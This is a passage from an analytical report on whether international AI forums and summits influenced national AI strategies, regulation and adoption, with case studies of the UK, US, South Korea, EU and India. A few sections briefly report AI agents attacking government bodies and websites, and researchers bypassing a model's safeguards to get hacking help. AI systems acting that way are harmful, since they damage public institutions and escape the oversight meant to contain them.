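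Governments also imitate each other to look respectable. A ministry may add an ethics chapter to its AI strategy because other serious strategies have one, without planning to enforce it. International principles are well suited to this kind of influence because they describe what a respectable policy looks like. But such a chapter is unlikely to change what the ministry's hospitals buy.

### Why similar policies don't reveal the cause

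If two neighbouring countries both promise to train their civil servants to use AI, one may have learned from the other, both may be competing with a third, or a donor may have insisted. They may also have decided separately because their civil servants had all started using the same chatbots. *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion* (2023) treats the rapid spread of lockdowns early in the Covid-19 pandemic as arguably a case of diffusion, but those governments were also facing the same virus.

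Das and Guha add that policies can look alike because officials face the same technical requirements or have only a few categories for describing AI. They argue that researchers need evidence of a relationship between the governments to identify a mechanism, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance, a shared professional network or a record of why officials designed the policy as they did.

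AI's prominence may also drive both the international discussion and national policy. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, compares news coverage and internet searches about AI with the timing of regulation. Its statistical tests could not establish whether public attention drove regulation or the two simply rose together. Regulation accelerated most sharply when AI journalism was most enthusiastic, which fits poorly with the argument that governments regulate because they are alarmed. The author suggests that regulators may respond to a technology's prominence as well as to its dangers.

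### What 74 national strategies have in common

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for national AI strategies in 205 countries and territories and found them in 95. They counted only documents that were strictly about AI and covered the whole country, excluding general digital strategies and plans for a single ministry. After dropping documents they could not obtain and those not in English, they had 74 national strategies, including some updates of earlier ones. They added three regional strategies, from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

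Faveri and Bhasin read the strategies and listed recurring themes under three headings: goals, approaches (the means of reaching the goals) and principles. They then reread each strategy and scored every theme 1 if it was present and 0 if it was absent, keeping the words that justified each 1. A single sentence about research therefore counts as much as a chapter with a budget. They do not report whether two people coding the same strategy would have agreed.

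| Theme | National strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human dignity; diversity and inclusion | Fewer than 35 each |
| Public consultation; legislation and regulation | Fewer than 30 each |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

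Governments agree most on promises that are popular and easy to make. Almost every strategy endorses ethical AI, but far fewer contain demanding commitments, such as consulting the public or protecting human rights. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence-within-convergence" and warn that ethical language without substance could erode public trust, which Guterres and Cormann hope international principles will build.

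The results also seem to weigh against the fear argument, since governments frightened by the forums would presumably have planned more rules and less automation. Few strategies focus on legislation, while many discuss using AI in the public sector. Bangladesh and Israel, for example, both published strategies in 2024 that describe automation as a way to improve public services. A government can publish an enthusiastic strategy and still pass a restrictive law a year later, so laws need separate study.

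The totals are not clear evidence that the strategies have converged, because 71 out of 74 may only mean that nearly everyone supported research from the start. Faveri and Bhasin also charted each theme by year, and found that principles such as reliability and the ability to explain an AI system's decisions became more common after 2020. This is better evidence of change, but they counted strategies rather than calculating percentages, and the number of strategies varied from year to year. They had three from 2017, 18 from 2019 and five from 2022. A theme that appeared in 17 of the 2019 strategies and all five from 2022 would seem to fall steeply on the chart, although its share had risen from 94 to 100 per cent. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledged the problem, but thought percentages would also mislead because some years had so few strategies.

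The study also describes the causes of convergence as underexplored. It can show which ideas are common, but not whether the OECD, the UN or a summit made them common.

### African strategies and the African Union

Of the three regions, Africa had the closest match between national strategies and the regional one. The national and regional strategies all stress growth, benefits to society, ethical use and data protection, and only two national goals were missing from the African Union's text. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little AI expertise used the continental strategy as a template. If so, this would be evidence that international forums influence national policy.

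The dates don't support the claim that Africa's early national AI strategies followed the African Union's, which was adopted in 2024. OECD's *AI governance in Africa* dates Mauritius's strategy to 2018, Egypt's to 2020, Rwanda's to 2022 and Benin's to 2023. All four countries are on Faveri and Bhasin's list of those with accessible strategies. Early drafts of the African Union's strategy might have influenced Benin's, but are very unlikely to have influenced Mauritius's. Where the older strategies match the African Union's, it may have borrowed from its members, or they may all have drawn on the same ideas.

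The European comparison has a similar weakness. Faveri and Bhasin compared EU members' strategies, most of them several years old, with a European Commission plan from 2025. The 2018 plan it grew out of could have influenced the members, but checking that would require a separate comparison. The match was also uneven. Members agreed with the Commission about skills and economic ambition, but they paid less attention to diversity and inclusion and mentioned human rights as a goal more often than the Commission did.

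The African Union could still have influenced countries that wrote their strategies later. Kenya's 2025 strategy states an ambition to become Africa's leading AI hub. Faveri and Bhasin think this ambition reflects continental priorities, but it looks at least as much like competition with other African countries.

Egypt offers a better test because it published its first strategy in 2020, before the African Union's text, and an update in 2025, after it. Influence would be more plausible if the update added points that appear in the continental strategy but not in Egypt's first one, especially if those points were unusual. Researchers could also compare the African Union's text with Latin American strategies. Growth and ethical use are such common aims that Peru's strategy might match the text almost as well as Kenya's does. If so, the close match between African strategies and the text would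 be very weak evidence of influence.

### Whether national plans resemble UN texts

Singh, Dua and Shehu, in *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, compared the vocabulary, rather than the themes, of AI policy documents from 53 countries, the EU and six UN-linked organisations. They used software that groups words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic, and identified 18 topics. A text that often uses words such as "patient", "clinical" and "consent", for example, scores highly on a health topic. Two documents that cover the same topics in similar proportions probably have similar priorities.

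Documents from international bodies other than the EU and the World Bank had little in common with national plans. The UN Secretariat and the UN's telecommunications agency had taken on broad, leading roles in AI, but their topics hardly appeared in the countries' documents. Singh and colleagues conclude that top-down influence from UN bodies "is not apparent in the AI plans". France's plan is a small exception, as it shares a topic with documents from UNESCO, which is based in Paris.

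This is only moderate evidence that forums change little. The World Health Organization writes about health, so its documents differ from a strategy for a whole economy. Singh himself says in *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (Project Syndicate, 2026) that national AI health strategies would be the proper comparison. A government can also take an idea from the UN and express it in its own words. The six organisations do not include the OECD, whose Principles are among the most obvious candidates for influencing national policy.

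The World Bank and several countries, including India, Uganda and Egypt, share a topic whose prominent words concern farmers, start-ups and emerging markets. Almost any plan for economic development would mention these. Singh and colleagues think the overlap may reflect the bank's historic role in developing countries. Records of the bank's loans or advice on AI could show whether it changed these countries' plans or merely described the same problems.

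The EU's influence is easier to trace because in 2019 it asked each member state to write an AI policy, according to Singh and colleagues. Faveri and Bhasin's collection also has more documents from that year than from any other. The OECD adopted its Principles in the same year, so a researcher who looked only at dates could easily credit the OECD with strategies that the EU had requested.

The two studies are compatible, even though one finds ethical AI almost everywhere and the other finds few traces of the UN. Faveri and Bhasin record whether a theme appears at all, while the topic method gives more weight to subjects that take up more of a document. A government can include a page on ethics that agrees with UN recommendations and spend the other sixty pages on its own industries.

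### Shared vocabulary and different rules

The same pattern appears in rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no company at the frontier of AI development. They recorded provisions for assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

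The duties that do apply fall mostly on those who use, buy or distribute AI rather than on those who build it, and these are the rules most likely to affect adoption. But four-fifths of the official bodies responsible for them had their mandates before general-purpose AI existed, and were already supervising the same firms for other reasons. For example, a bank may have to report a chatbot's failure because of an old banking rule. The summits since 2023 cannot have created these older rules, though they may have changed how regulators apply them.

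Das and Guha studied the public registers in which governments list the AI systems they use. They collected 8,368 records from 17 registers and inventories covering 72 countries and checked which of 23 kinds of information each register had a field for. If governments were copying one another's forms, registers from around the same time might be more alike than registers from different periods. The researchers compared pairs that started within two years of each other with pairs further apart, then repeatedly shuffled the dates to see what differences chance would produce. They found no significant convergence and no clear grouping by region.

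The test covered so few registers that it could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that governments can adopt the general idea of a register and then design their own. Governments usually asked for basic descriptions of systems but rarely for information about risks, appeals or outside evaluations, which would most help the public check a system.

### Testing the influence of the OECD and UNESCO

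OECD principles "now influence policy development across more than 70 countries", according to the Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026). That number may come from the OECD's policy database, which Faveri and Bhasin mention covers more than 70 jurisdictions. But a country can appear in that database even if the OECD influenced none of its policies.

Shared wording is sometimes better evidence of influence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. Two bodies are unlikely to write the same technical definition independently. The match shows that an international text can enter binding law, but not that it made the law stricter or looser, or that Europe would have had no law without it.

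A broader test would examine whether countries' AI policies moved towards the OECD Principles after their governments formally adhered, and whether they moved further than policies in similar countries that did not adhere over the same years. The test could include Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay, which *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) lists among the adherents that are not OECD members. The results would be hard to interpret because governments choose whether to adhere, and those already planning an AI policy are probably the most willing.

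*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) lists none of the six Gulf Cooperation Council states as taking part in the OECD Principles or the Council of Europe's convention, but lists all six as taking part in UNESCO's recommendation and the UN's 2024 text on AI. All six have national strategies, which generally rely on ethical principles rather than binding rules. Evidently a government can write a policy similar to the OECD Principles without adhering to them. But the Gulf states are a poor control group, because the same ideas could have reached them through UNESCO or, in Saudi Arabia's case, through the G20.

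The effect of UNESCO's direct work with governments may be easier to test. UNESCO assesses how ready countries are for AI and says it has worked with nearly 60 of them, as quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In Chile, it spent a year on an assessment with the government and recommended updates to the national AI policy. This is a documented relationship of the sort Das and Guha ask for. Because countries complete their assessments at different times, researchers could check whether those that finished early adopted UNESCO's specific recommendations sooner than those still waiting. They would have to allow for the possibility that the keenest governments volunteered first.

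### What the G7's compliance scores measure

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, has published reports since 1996 on whether G7 members keep their summit promises. Its *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made at the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. Analysts searched public documents and news reports for relevant actions between 18 June 2025 and 1 June 2026. They gave each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or acting against the commitment.

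One commitment was to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized firms, including support for access to computing power. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the EU scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The average across the eight members was +0.75. The group in effect converts an average to a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2, which gives 87.5 per cent, rounded to 88.

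A score of 0 converts to 50 per cent, so a government can get 50 per cent for work that it has not finished. The 88 per cent figure doesn't measure how much of the promised money governments delivered or what share of small firms received help.

This was a promise to increase adoption. So was another of the 20 commitments, to adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains, which also averaged +0.75. None of the 20 was about AI's dangers. If the G7 influenced its members through these promises, it pushed them to use more AI, the opposite of what the fear argument would predict. But the 20 were a selection, so they don't show the overall balance of what the leaders agreed.

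The US score on small firms covers only one kind of programme, and the United States got +1 for AI in energy. It would be wrong to infer from the small-firms score that the US government, which complains that forums slow adoption, neglects adoption itself. It would also be wrong to credit the G7 with everything Canada did for its small firms.

A high score may reflect what governments had already planned. The promise about small firms was to "sustain" investments, so a government that already had a suitable programme could comply largely by keeping it. The officials who negotiate the wording of summit promises also have good reason to include projects that their finance ministries have already approved. The analysts count actions taken after the summit but do not compare them with what each government was doing or had budgeted for beforehand.

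Scores on other subjects partly support this explanation. Members averaged 100 per cent on strengthening border management, which several of them wanted for domestic reasons, but only 31 per cent on producing a joint roadmap for the trade in critical minerals, which required new collective work. However, they also scored 100 per cent on biodiversity, which doesn't fit the pattern as well. The overall average fell from 96 per cent after the 2023 summit to 92 per cent after 2024 and 80 per cent after 2025. The group assessed different promises each time, so the fall may not mean that governments became less reliable.

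To find out whether the promise about small firms had an effect, researchers would need spending figures from before and after the summit, both for the G7 and for comparable countries outside it, perhaps Australia and South Korea. In an invented example, G7 governments raise their support for AI adoption from $10 to $14 per small firm, while the comparison countries raise theirs from $9 to $12. The G7 increase is $4, but $3 of that would probably have happened anyway, so the promise's estimated effect is $1. This estimate is reasonable only if support was growing at about the same rate in both groups before the summit.

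The comparison should also begin before the negotiations, since a government may act in anticipation of a summit. France perhaps did this when it launched its AI evaluation institute a month before hosting a summit.

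## What happened to policy in five places after international meetings

Histories of single places can sometimes show what officials were doing in the weeks around a summit, which comparisons of dozens of countries cannot. The United Kingdom, the United States, South Korea, the European Union and India all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and all have made major decisions on AI since.

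A forum probably contributed to a decision if officials made it soon after a meeting or while preparing for one, cited the meeting as a reason, and had no equally good domestic reason. The last condition is the hardest to meet because new AI models reached all five places at about the same time.

### AI safety institutes and their network

AI safety institutes are the clearest product of the summits. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the Bletchley meeting in November 2023. By the end of the Seoul summit in May 2024, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced plans for their own, and the EU had suggested that its AI Office would do the same job, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link the institutes in a network. India and France each announced an institute in late January 2025, less than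 two weeks before the Paris summit, which they co-chaired.

The release of ChatGPT can explain why governments worried about AI in 2023, but the summits better explain why so many of them responded within about 15 months by founding the same kind of institute, usually under the same name. Britain's institute grew out of an earlier taskforce, so the summits mostly spread a British idea to other countries.

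The institutes gave governments engineers who can test advanced models, which most governments had lacked. Britain's institute published Inspect, free software for evaluating models. The American institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI by autumn 2024, according to Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024). The Trump administration continued the practice. On 5 May 2026 the renamed American institute announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release, according to the accounting firm EY.

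However, the institutes gained almost no power over the companies. Brookings noted in 2024 that they were not regulators, and two years later that was still true in both founding countries. The British institute relies on companies' cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that this does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) says that the American institute cannot restrict models, has too little money and lacks a confirmed director.

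The institutes test the most advanced models but cannot stop a school or clinic from using any of them. If they have affected ordinary adoption at all, it was probably because their tests gave buyers confidence, but nobody seems to have measured that effect.

### United Kingdom

Britain built the first institute but has still not passed a law on frontier AI. It came closest to promising one in July 2024, eight months after the Bletchley summit. In the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for parliament, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, according to Deniston, Edwards and Bond in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The summit had been about the same models, so it may have contributed to the promise, but no bill followed.

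The government instead published the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, a growth plan for using and building more AI. Its author, the investor Matt Clifford, had helped to organise the Bletchley summit on catastrophic AI risk, but evidently still favoured adoption. The plan came out a month before the Paris summit, so the optimism there can't have caused it.

Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, as Kraus points out. The timing suggests that the summit had some influence, but two other explanations seem at least as good. Britain had just refused to sign the Paris statement partly because the text did too little on national security, so focusing on security was already its policy. The new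 name also suited the Trump administration, which disliked talk of safety and bias, at a time when Britain needed American companies to keep sharing their models.

In May 2026 the King's Speech listed 37 bills and mentioned no further regulation of AI. One bill would let firms test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026).

Pressure for a law returned in the autumn, after AI agents from American laboratories attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer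 quoted by Breese thought the copyright claim overstated the law, because a developer who copies unlicensed material usually risks a civil lawsuit rather than prosecution.

Narayan then moved some way towards legislation. On 12 October he announced that the government would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human oversight, and would look at how to report near misses (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). The government also tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). The recent incidents are the obvious cause. The warning about AI also led to more adoption. The same announcement expanded the government's own use of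 AI because two pilots had found and fixed more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in its computer systems.

By December, British ministers were citing international negotiations as a reason to delay AI legislation. Britain, which will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, wants the group to agree on common safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He said that no single country could pass such a law and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). Another argument against regulating was officials' fear that a new regulator would cause the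 AI Security Institute, which came out of the summit era, to lose its early access to American tools.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee had listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment. Its case was that adoption needs trust, which it said the recent incidents had damaged. As a reason to use more AI, the committee also cited estimates from an international body, the OECD, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth.

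Bletchley contributed a lot to the institute's standing and may have contributed something to the 2024 promise, which was not kept. It made no visible contribution to any restriction on using AI. Growth policy and dependence on American models explain most of the rest.

### United States

President Biden signed his main executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order applied mainly to the government rather than the private sector, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The White House may have wanted the order ready for the summit, but it had been working on domestic AI policy for months and had already obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies. The summit could have influenced the order's date without changing much of its content.

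Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Mondaq, 2026). He had promised to do so during his campaign, which is enough to explain the decision. The revocation also came three weeks before the Paris summit, so nothing that happened there could have caused it.

The history of Executive Order 14409 begins with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what it could do to the financial sector, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). An early draft of the order asked for 90 days of government access to advanced models before their release. Industry complained, and Trump called off the signing planned for 21 May. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't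 want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". The version he signed on 2 June asked for a month, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up the process in stages. Agencies first develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together. The process is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences or permits.

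The order does not mention any international forum, summit or agreement. Its stated purposes are national security and American dominance in AI, and it praises the administration for accelerating "responsible AI adoption". It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including the covered models where appropriate. The order is consistent with Washington's rejection of global governance, since American agencies do the testing and no foreign body has a say.

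Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration went much further. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, a public Anthropic model, and got it to perform hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. The Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

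The shutdown was the most abrupt restriction on AI use in any of the five places, and no multilateral forum asked for it. Anthropic and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders objected that other available models could do the same things. If the forums had any influence, it was probably toward wider access. The G7 leaders met in Évian while the models were offline, and Axios reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led talks on the sidelines about expanding access to advanced AI. It is unclear whether those talks sped up the restoration. Reynolds's fear about access is easier to understand given that a decision in Washington had already cut British users off from a leading model once that year.

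OpenAI had seen what happened to its competitor, and on 26 June it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in name only. The centre is a long-standing opponent of the administration, but the events of June fit its description fairly well. Agencies finalised the framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

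Another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry followed on 29 September (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The administration was far more likely to be responding to reports that week that OpenAI's agents had gone after American government websites than to the UN Security Council's discussion of loss of control over AI on 23 September, since it had just told the Council not to drift towards global governance.

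The forums contributed very little to American policy after January 2025. The repeal resulted from an election, and oversight returned because of new models and security incidents.

### South Korea

South Korea offers the strongest case that a summit led to binding rules. It co-hosted the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act that December. The law took effect on 22 January 2026 (CoinGeek, 2026). *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the law made South Korea the first country with legal safety requirements for frontier AI.

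The Act requires developers of high-performance AI to meet safety obligations, providers of generative AI to be transparent about it, and humans to oversee "high-impact" AI, for example in healthcare or nuclear safety. The oversight requirement could directly affect adoption. A hospital that wants an AI system to sort patients has to pay people to supervise it, and may decide the system is no longer worth buying.

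Officials presented the law as a way to compete. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the country wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers and hopes the Act will help. The science ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation". The ministry will generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration (2026), a US government agency. Start-ups still complained that the law's wording was vague and that compliance could hold them back.

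South Korea was considering an AI law before the summits began. A subcommittee of the National Assembly approved an AI bill in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley. That bill lapsed when the parliament's term ended, a week after the Seoul summit, and the new parliament took the subject up again. The new parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had co-hosted the summit, before it passed the Act, so the law can hardly have been his personal project. The EU had also just adopted its AI Act, which, like the Korean Act, combines duties for risky uses with duties for the most powerful models. Korean legislators could have taken the idea from the EU without any summit.

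The summit's influence is more plausible for two parts of the Act, the AI Safety Research Institute and the safety obligations for frontier models. South Korea had announced an institute around the time of the summit, and the Act, according to Cooley (2026), provides a legal basis for it. Sixteen companies had also made voluntary promises on frontier model safety in Seoul. The case for the summit's influence would be fairly strong if the bill of February 2023 had no frontier duties and the legislators' records mention the summit. Without that evidence, the summit probably deserves some credit for the institute, possibly some for the frontier duties, and little for the rules on high-impact AI, which matter most for adoption.

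### European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the Bletchley summit. The proposal already contained the parts that most affect users of AI: bans on a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and a long list of duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit. No AI summit can have caused these. The final Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, but that definition doesn't explain why the EU chose to regulate.

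The EU added rules for general-purpose models later, mainly in response to ChatGPT. The European Parliament had voted for such rules in June 2023, before the first summit. France, Germany and Italy later opposed them, only weeks after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, which counts against the argument that warnings make governments regulate. The EU still adopted binding rules.

The EU began to retreat from AI regulation in 2025. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act. The Paris summit gave European leaders an audience for their promise of simpler rules, but they already had several reasons to change course. Kraus notes that France had questioned the liability directive well before Trump's election, and that the Trump administration later lobbied against the AI Act's implementation.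 European companies also wanted relief from the rules.

The largest change was the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin six days later, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's practical reason was that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready, and its broader reason was competitiveness. The delay went ahead even though the EU had ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention in May and the UN's Global Dialogue had met in early July.

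The same amendment banned AI apps that "nudify" people in photographs, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban does restrict AI use, and the UN's Scientific Panel had warned about this same harm to children. But the Panel published its warning on 1 July, less than four weeks before the amendment came into force, too late to have prompted it. The harm was also already happening in Europe, so legislators did not need the UN to tell them about it.

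The forums therefore contributed a definition to the AI Act and perhaps made its later relaxation slightly easier to justify politically. The EU's own politics had much more influence on both the Act and its relaxation.

### India

India has talked a great deal about AI at international meetings but has passed no AI law. In April 2023, before any of the summits, the government told parliament that it was not considering one.

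India briefly tried a strict rule. On 1 March 2024, four months after the country endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, its electronics ministry told companies to get the government's permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still under test. The immediate cause was almost certainly domestic, although the timing could suggest that Bletchley's call for testing had influenced the ministry. A week before the rule, Google's Gemini chatbot had answered a question about whether Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a minister had said that the answer broke Indian law. Start-ups protested, and the ministry dropped the rule within about two weeks.

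The ministry published its *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025, three months before the New Delhi summit. The guidelines recommend relying on existing laws, with no separate AI law unless the risks change. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". They also give a role to the AI safety institute that India had announced just before the Paris summit. The New Delhi summit may have created a deadline, because India would have looked unprepared if it had hosted without a policy of its own. The content followed a preference for growth that India already held before Bletchley.

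As host, India then brought that preference to the New Delhi summit, so Indian policy influenced the forum more than the forum influenced Indian policy. The exception is again the safety institute, which India might not have founded when it did, or under that name, if other summit participants had not already founded theirs.

### Rules that restricted the use of AI

There is no clear evidence in any of the five places that international discussion of risk led to a rule restricting the use of AI. Governments did adopt such rules, but other causes explain each rule better.

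| Restriction | Dates | Who or what it affected | Best explanation | Contribution of the forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: bans and high-risk duties | Proposed 2021; bans apply since February 2025, most high-risk duties postponed | Banned practices; later, uses such as hiring and credit | The Commission's own plans from before the summits | The OECD's definition of an AI system |
| India's permission rule | March 2024 | Companies offering under-tested models | A chatbot's answer about the prime minister | None apparent |
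| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, most fines deferred | High-impact uses, generative AI, frontier developers | Earlier bills, competition and the EU's example | Possible for the frontier duties |
| US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | From June 2026; Fable 5 back after 19 days | Foreign nationals by order; in practice, all users | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | None apparent |
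| EU ban on nudification apps | Since December 2026 | Apps that create sexualised images of real people | Harm that had already occurred | None apparent |

The closest any summit came to a restriction was in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to deploy models that exceed them. If a company ever holds back a model for that reason, the summit will be partly responsible. But the promise is voluntary, lets each company choose its own thresholds, and covers the release of new models rather than the use of existing ones.

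In several cases governments loosened or delayed rules while the international discussion of danger continued or grew. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI in the month of the first Global Dialogue, and Britain cited the hope of a G20 agreement as a reason not to legislate alone. The British example suggests that a forum can slow regulation by giving ministers a reason to wait, an effect that neither Kratsios nor Guterres describes. That may help adoption in the short run, although British firms that want to know the eventual rules will also have to wait.

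Governments have responded much faster to new capabilities and incidents than to meetings. The Trump administration opposed AI regulation for more than a year, then created a system for reviewing new models within two months of the Mythos announcement. British ministers began looking for new legal powers within weeks of the attacks on government websites. Warnings from forums may have prepared officials to take such events seriously, though that effect would be almost impossible to trace. Even that preparation seems unnecessary in light of the American case, since the Trump administration dismissed the warnings and still reacted as strongly as any other government.

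These five places differ from the countries that Kratsios worries about. All have big ministries, and most have their own AI testers, so their officials can dispute a UN warning or ignore it. An international forum is more likely to cause a restriction in a country where only a few officials work on AI.

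## Whether risk warnings hold back the use of AI

Almost none of the restrictions in those five places can be traced to a forum, so the policy route gives the fear argument little support there. Warnings could still work through the belief route, by making people and firms unwilling to use AI that the law allows. If they do, the effect should show up in figures on AI use, in the reasons non-users give, or in experiments on people who hear the warnings.

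### AI use in countries active in the forums

Microsoft, which sells AI products, estimates the share of working-age people (15 to 64) in each country who used any company's generative AI products during a given period. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) starts with anonymised data from Microsoft software, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. It estimates that 16.3 per cent of the world's working-age people used AI in the second half of 2025 and 17.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1 per cent, and the United States ranked 21st with 31.3 per cent.

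AI adoption among working-age people worldwide rose to 18.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) puts the United States at 33.0 per cent, still in 21st place. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) gives the number of economies as 147. For the UAE, RYT9 reports 73.3 per cent and IT之家 reports 70.1 per cent, which may be a repeat of the first-quarter figure.

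These figures measure how many people use AI, so someone who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as a programmer who works with one all day. The estimates are probably also less reliable where few people use Microsoft's software. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD analysis, starts from website traffic instead, which may count one person twice if they visit the same site from a phone and a laptop.

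If the forums put people off AI, the countries most involved in them might be expected to use it less.

| Country | Part in the forums | Working-age people using AI, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Will host the 2028 summit | 70.1% |
| Norway | Helped to launch the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models; signed the Paris Call | 48.6% |
| France | Hosted the 2025 summit; convened the Security Council meeting on AI safety | 47.8% |
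| United Kingdom | Hosted the 2023 summit | 42.2% |
| Switzerland | Will host the 2027 summit | 37.8% |
| South Korea | Co-hosted the 2024 summit | 37.1% |
| United States | Refused to sign the Paris statement; voted against the UN panel's members | 31.3% |

The forums' leading critic comes last in this table. India, which hosted the 2026 summit, is the only host outside Microsoft's top 25. But the table is weak evidence against the argument that risk warnings hold back the use of AI, because a country's wealth affects both columns. Rich countries have more office jobs, better internet connections and more people who can afford a subscription. They also have the money and diplomats to host summits. They would therefore tend to be active in the forums and use AI heavily even if the forums reduced use somewhat.

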